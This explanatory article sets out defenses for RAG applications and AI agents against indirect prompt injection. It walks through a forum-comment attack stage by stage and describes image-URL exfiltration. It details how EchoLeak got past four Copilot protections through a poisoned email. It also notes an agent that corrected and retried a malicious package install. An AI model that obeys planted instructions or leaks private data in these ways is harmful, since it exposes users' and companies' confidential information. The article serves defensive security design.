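Ordinary code should check the user's identity and select the documents they are allowed to read before the model receives any text. If the developer instead puts the user's role and the company's access rules in the prompt and relies on the model to apply them, a skilled attacker could use prompt injection to impersonate another user, as NVIDIA warned in November 2023. The model would also have already received the document it is supposed to withhold.

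Models make mistakes with access rules even when nobody is trying to trick them. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) gave models a user's permissions and a question about a database. In one test, GPT-4o-mini refused 70.8% of the requests it should have refused. Having a model then check the proposed database query raised the refusal rate to 86.2%. The study used small models that are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. But the researchers worked out the right answers with ordinary code, and any builder with the same rules could do the same. *ARBITER* (2025), a system that uses an LLM to enforce access by role, reached 85% accuracy on synthetic data, which its developers acknowledged wasn't yet good enough to deploy.

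Controls outside the model may also withstand adaptive attackers better than defenses inside it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a system that controls an agent's use of tools. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, and an attack adapted to it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers call the contrast with defenses inside the model "suggestive, not conclusive" because they tried only one handwritten adaptive attack.

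### Logs as an unprotected copy

An application can enforce all these permissions and still write the protected text into a log. In a 2024 example, Harang keeps notes on job candidates on his company laptop. He builds a RAG application on them with a cloud-hosted model and asks for a summary of his recent interviews. The logging system stores both the response and the prompt, which contains long excerpts from the notes, so anyone who can read the logs can read about the candidates.

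Harang prefers not to log prompts or responses at all. The next best option is to log them only when users opt in, or to let users opt out permanently. He considers logging acceptable if users can opt out of each request or if the company severely restricts who can read the logs and for what purpose. He rates always giving everything to the team that runs the model as bad. If another company hosts the model, he wants a contract that forbids logging.

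This advice conflicts with the National Cyber Security Centre's. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones can reveal them. A company that follows Harang's first choice may have no record of what a poisoned document made the assistant tell an employee.

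As a partial solution, the Kill Chain post suggests logging the sources included in each answer. If the log holds only document identifiers and version numbers, an investigator can trace a bad answer to its source, and the store's permissions still determine who can read the text. The store would have to keep old versions, since an attacker could edit the document after the attack. The investigator also wouldn't have the answer, so an application that handles sensitive actions may need full logs under the tight restrictions that Harang considers acceptable.

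## Limiting the damage when a poisoned document gets through

Filters and write restrictions will miss some poisoned documents, so Harang also plans for the ones that reach the model. In 2025, Lynch and Harang gave builders three principles for doing this:

- "Assume prompt injection" adapts an older security rule, "assume breach", under which a company plans as if an intruder is already inside its network.
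- "If the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it" means that a builder should treat everything in the context as available to whoever wrote the worst document in it.
- "Once tainted, always untrusted" means that a model's summary or translation of an untrusted document is untrusted too, because the model may have followed planted instructions while writing it.

Other companies start from the same assumption. Microsoft, in *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, also tells builders to expect some attacks to succeed.

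### The forum comment, stage by stage

The Kill Chain post divides an attack into five stages and suggests ways to interrupt each one. The table shows how NVIDIA's defenses apply to the RAG application that also collected comments from a developer forum.

| Stage | What happens | Defense | What it would have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recon | The attacker reads the documentation, provokes errors and tests what the web page will display | Limit who can use the application, remove detail from error messages and watch for probing | Much of the testing, but not the reading of public documentation |
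| Poison | The attacker posts a comment with hidden instructions, and the application copies it into the data store | Strip invisible characters and filter public sources | The hidden text, but not a plainly worded comment that the filter missed |
| Hijack | Another user's question retrieves the comment, and the model encodes the related documents for sending | Read forum comments and internal documents in separate model calls | The theft of internal documents |
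| Persist | The comment stays in the store and acts on later questions | Keep the calls separate and log the sources of each answer | Repeated attacks, once someone traces and deletes the comment |
| Impact | The victim's browser sends the encoded documents to the attacker's server | Remove web addresses from answers and restrict which sites the page may contact | The transfer of data |

The defenses against reconnaissance and poisoning depend on noticing something suspicious, while separate calls and limits on the web page can work even if nobody notices the injection. Microsoft (2025) calls this second kind of defense deterministic because it guarantees that a particular attack fails, and uses "probabilistic" for defenses that only make an attack less likely to succeed. Microsoft prefers deterministic defenses where it can use them, but nobody yet has a deterministic way to detect an injection.

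### Reading public and internal documents separately

Suppose an employee asks the application why a program keeps crashing. In the original design, the model receives the question, the poisoned forum comment and several internal bug reports together, so the injection can make the model encode the bug reports.

With separate calls, one receives the question and the forum comments, and the other receives the question and the bug reports. The injection can take over only the forum call, which has no bug reports to encode. The attacker's skill no longer matters much, because the model in that call can't reveal bug reports it never received.

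However, both calls still receive the question, so NVIDIA's claim that separation would prevent the theft of anything but untrusted data is slightly too strong. If an employee asks about crashes in an unannounced product, the question itself contains a secret, and an injection in the forum call can steal it. Earlier messages in the conversation create the same risk if the application includes them. A careful builder would give the forum call as little of the question and the earlier messages as possible.

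The application also has to present the two answers without undoing the separation. If a third model call merges them, text the attacker may control is back in the same context as private information. Ordinary code can avoid this by displaying the answers side by side.

This is most limiting when a question needs both kinds of document. If an employee asks which crashes reported on the forum the company has already fixed, one call can list the complaints and the other the fixes, but the employee has to match them. A builder could recover some of the lost function by letting the forum call return only bug numbers, which ordinary code checks and then uses to search the internal reports. This would stop an attacker from passing along an instruction, though they could still supply the wrong bug number.

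Separation also depends on knowing where text originally came from. If an employee pasted a poisoned web page into the company wiki, its text would still go to the internal call, along with the data the attacker wants.

### How a link or image carries data out

An injected instruction can make the model write a web address on the attacker's site with private information from the context added to the end. If the address is for an image, the victim's browser requests it automatically when displaying the answer, and the attacker's server records the address, including the private information. A link works the same way, except that the user has to click it.

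The security researcher Johann Rehberger published on this technique in mid-2023. More than two years later, NVIDIA reported that its red team was still finding the weakness in applications and recommended one or more of these remedies:

- The developer can set a content security policy, a list of approved sites that the browser enforces. Limiting images to those sites stops the browser from automatically contacting an unknown server.
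- The application can show the full address before opening a link, or require the user to copy and paste it. This gives the user a chance to refuse, but encoded data can look much like the long strings in ordinary links.
- Code can remove links, images and other active content that the model generated.
- As a last resort, the developer can turn off active content entirely.

Lynch and Harang recommended removing every link from the model's output and using only links from static sources. This is stricter than asking the user to inspect addresses. A RAG application loses little by it if ordinary code attaches the source links, though the assistant can no longer pass on a useful address it found in a document.

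An assistant with tools could also leak data by emailing it or writing it to a public code repository. Microsoft also warns of covert channels, where an attacker learns something by observing whether the assistant used a tool. Each observation can reveal one bit, so ten could distinguish among 1,024 (2^10) values, enough to identify one employee in a company of a thousand.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

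*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the security research group Aim Labs found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. The victim didn't have to open the email or click anything. When the victim later asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email, Copilot put sensitive information from its context into an image address, and the browser sent that information out.

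According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the flaw was reported to Microsoft in January 2025, the main fix came in May and public disclosure followed on June 11. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE's database entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Aim Labs demonstrated the attack, but Microsoft confirmed that it had affected no customers, according to Ravia.

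The researchers first had to get Copilot to retrieve the email. They wrote a long message and introduced each part as a guide to a different workplace subject, such as leave or joining the company. If the search divided the email into parts and embedded each one separately, the email would have many chances to match a question. They then got past four protections:

| Protection | How it failed |
|---|---|
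| A filter for injected instructions | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Removal of external links | The code recognized one way of writing links but missed another |
| A content security policy | It allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request |
| References to sources in the answer | The email told its reader not to mention it |

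The content security policy is a deterministic defense, and the browser enforced it correctly. But the policy controlled only which site the browser contacted, and one approved site passed the request on to the attacker. Anyone who writes a list of approved sites therefore has to check what each site will do with a request. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* includes a 2026 case in which Ayush Paul found a flaw in a web-fetching tool for Anthropic's Claude that was designed to prevent data theft.

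Simon Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack he had already seen in a dozen products. Such an attack needs all three parts of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. A builder who can't reliably block every way to send data out can therefore remove the private data from the LLM call instead.

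Reddy and Gujral reach a similar conclusion, arguing that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had never used email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. They suggest answering from internal sources by default and including outside material only when the user asks for it. They acknowledge that Copilot might then ignore some relevant information. They worked from published descriptions of the flaw and did not reproduce the attack or run experiments, but their reasoning is sound and is the same as the reasoning for using separate model calls.

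### Following untrusted data through an application

NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* (February 2025) defines taint tracing as marking a process once it has received untrusted data, then blocking sensitive tools or requiring a person to approve their use. Sensitive tools include any that act with the user's authority, such as those that send email or make purchases. NVIDIA's author page for Martin Sablotny, an architect, lists the post, and Lynch and Harang used its autonomy levels in their talk.

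The levels describe how much of an application's path the model chooses. The path counts below are illustrations.

| Level | How the application runs | Possible paths | NVIDIA's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One request leads to one model call | 1 | Use ordinary API security |
| 1 | Several steps run in a fixed order | 1 | Trace the data by hand and order the steps so that untrusted data can't reach sensitive tools |
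| 2 | The model chooses a branch at fixed points, with no loops | 2^3 = 8, for three two-way choices | List the paths, isolate or clean untrusted data, and consider requiring approval |
| 3 | The model chooses each step and can repeat steps | 5^10, or about 9.8 million, for ten steps and five tools | Clean untrusted data, trace taint while the agent runs, and consider requiring approval |

In a fixed RAG pipeline, a builder can trace the taint on paper. A forum comment retrieved from the data store taints the context, which taints the answer the model writes from it, and the web page then displays that answer. If the application has no other tools, the page is the only place where the comment can cause an outside action, so the builder knows to put the controls there.

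An agent that runs in a loop can use a tainted result to choose its next search, write to its memory, and then use that memory to choose a tool. Lynch and Harang showed an agent trying to install a malicious package from a misspelled address. The installation failed, so the agent corrected the misspelling and tried again. A builder who mapped only the original command would have missed the second attempt.

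NVIDIA calls taint tracing "almost intractable" for Level 3 systems in general, yet recommends it for them. The advice makes sense if the software traces taint while the agent runs. A builder can't list every path in advance, but the software can mark a session as soon as it reads an outside document and restrict the agent's tools from then on. But such a simple mark spreads quickly. An email assistant would become tainted at the first outside message, and every later reply would need approval, even if it had nothing to do with that message.

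NVIDIA's own examples put RAG at different levels because the level depends on the application's design. The Kill Chain post calls its forum application Level 1, while the February 2025 post uses a company RAG pipeline as its example of Level 2. An application that always searches once and then answers is Level 1. It is Level 2 if the model decides whether to search or which of several sources to use, and Level 3 if the model can judge the results, rewrite the search and keep trying. A developer might add that last feature just to improve the answers, but it also makes the application much harder to secure.

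NVIDIA found that most of the risk came from an application's tools, so a higher autonomy level doesn't by itself make the application more dangerous. A Level 3 assistant that can only search and summarize may do less harm than a Level 1 pipeline that automatically pays invoices.

### The burden of approval prompts

In 2025, Lynch and Harang advised builders to track untrusted data and add manual approval as needed. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, a January 2026 NVIDIA post listed under Harang's name, explains why builders should keep approval requests rare. People who have to approve actions repeatedly may start approving them without reading. For example, if an assistant asks for approval 40 times each working day and one request in six months is malicious, the user has to catch that one among roughly 5,000.

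NVIDIA advises against remembering a user's earlier approval of risky actions, even though this would reduce the number of approval prompts. A user might approve a legitimate email, and instructions in a poisoned document could then make the assistant send another under the same permission. The post recommends that the operating system block most dangerous actions, so that the user decides only unusual cases. Some actions should stay blocked even if the user approves them. The post is mainly about coding agents, but the same problem arises with an assistant that reads outside documents and has powerful tools.

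A second model is not a safe substitute for the person. In a July 2026 post listed on Becca Lynch's author page, NVIDIA reported that attackers routinely defeat both instructions to behave safely and models assigned to judge an agent's actions. It recommends enforcing controls outside the model and blocking network connections by default.

Network limits made the red team's attacks slower and less reliable, but the team still got agents to reveal credentials in the chat. Such a leak matters less when the attack comes from a poisoned document, because the document's author usually can't see the victim's conversation. Blocking outside connections should therefore protect a RAG application better than those tests suggest, as long as the assistant can't send messages through an approved service.

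*Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, posted by NVIDIA's safety and security teams in August 2026, states that a suspicious filter result may reduce what an agent is allowed to do, but a clean result must never give it more access. Under this rule, the agent gains no new permission to send email or open files when a poisoned document passes a filter.

### False answers without tools

None of these controls stops a poisoned document from making an answer wrong. An assistant with no tools, no links and no private data can still repeat a false drug dose. In 2025, Lynch and Harang advised builders to "accept misinformation risk", give citations and educate users. The January 2026 post similarly treats manipulated output as the user's responsibility.

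Accepting the risk is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. It is much harder to defend for a medication assistant, where the user may be asking because they don't know the answer. A false answer can also lead the user to do what the application's controls prevent the assistant from doing. For example, an assistant that can't send data or display a link can still tell an employee to phone a number and read out a password.

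User education works best when it gives people a simple rule. A company can tell employees that its assistant will never ask for a password, and an employee who remembered this could have recognized the payroll attack immediately. Telling people to check every important answer is less realistic, for the same reason that constant approval prompts fail.

Citations help readers spot a poisoned document when the source is obviously wrong for the question, such as a stranger's email cited for a payroll policy. They help less when the document looks official, because a reader who follows the citation will find the same false claim there and may trust the answer more. Showing the document's author and who can edit it would give the reader better grounds for doubt than a link alone.
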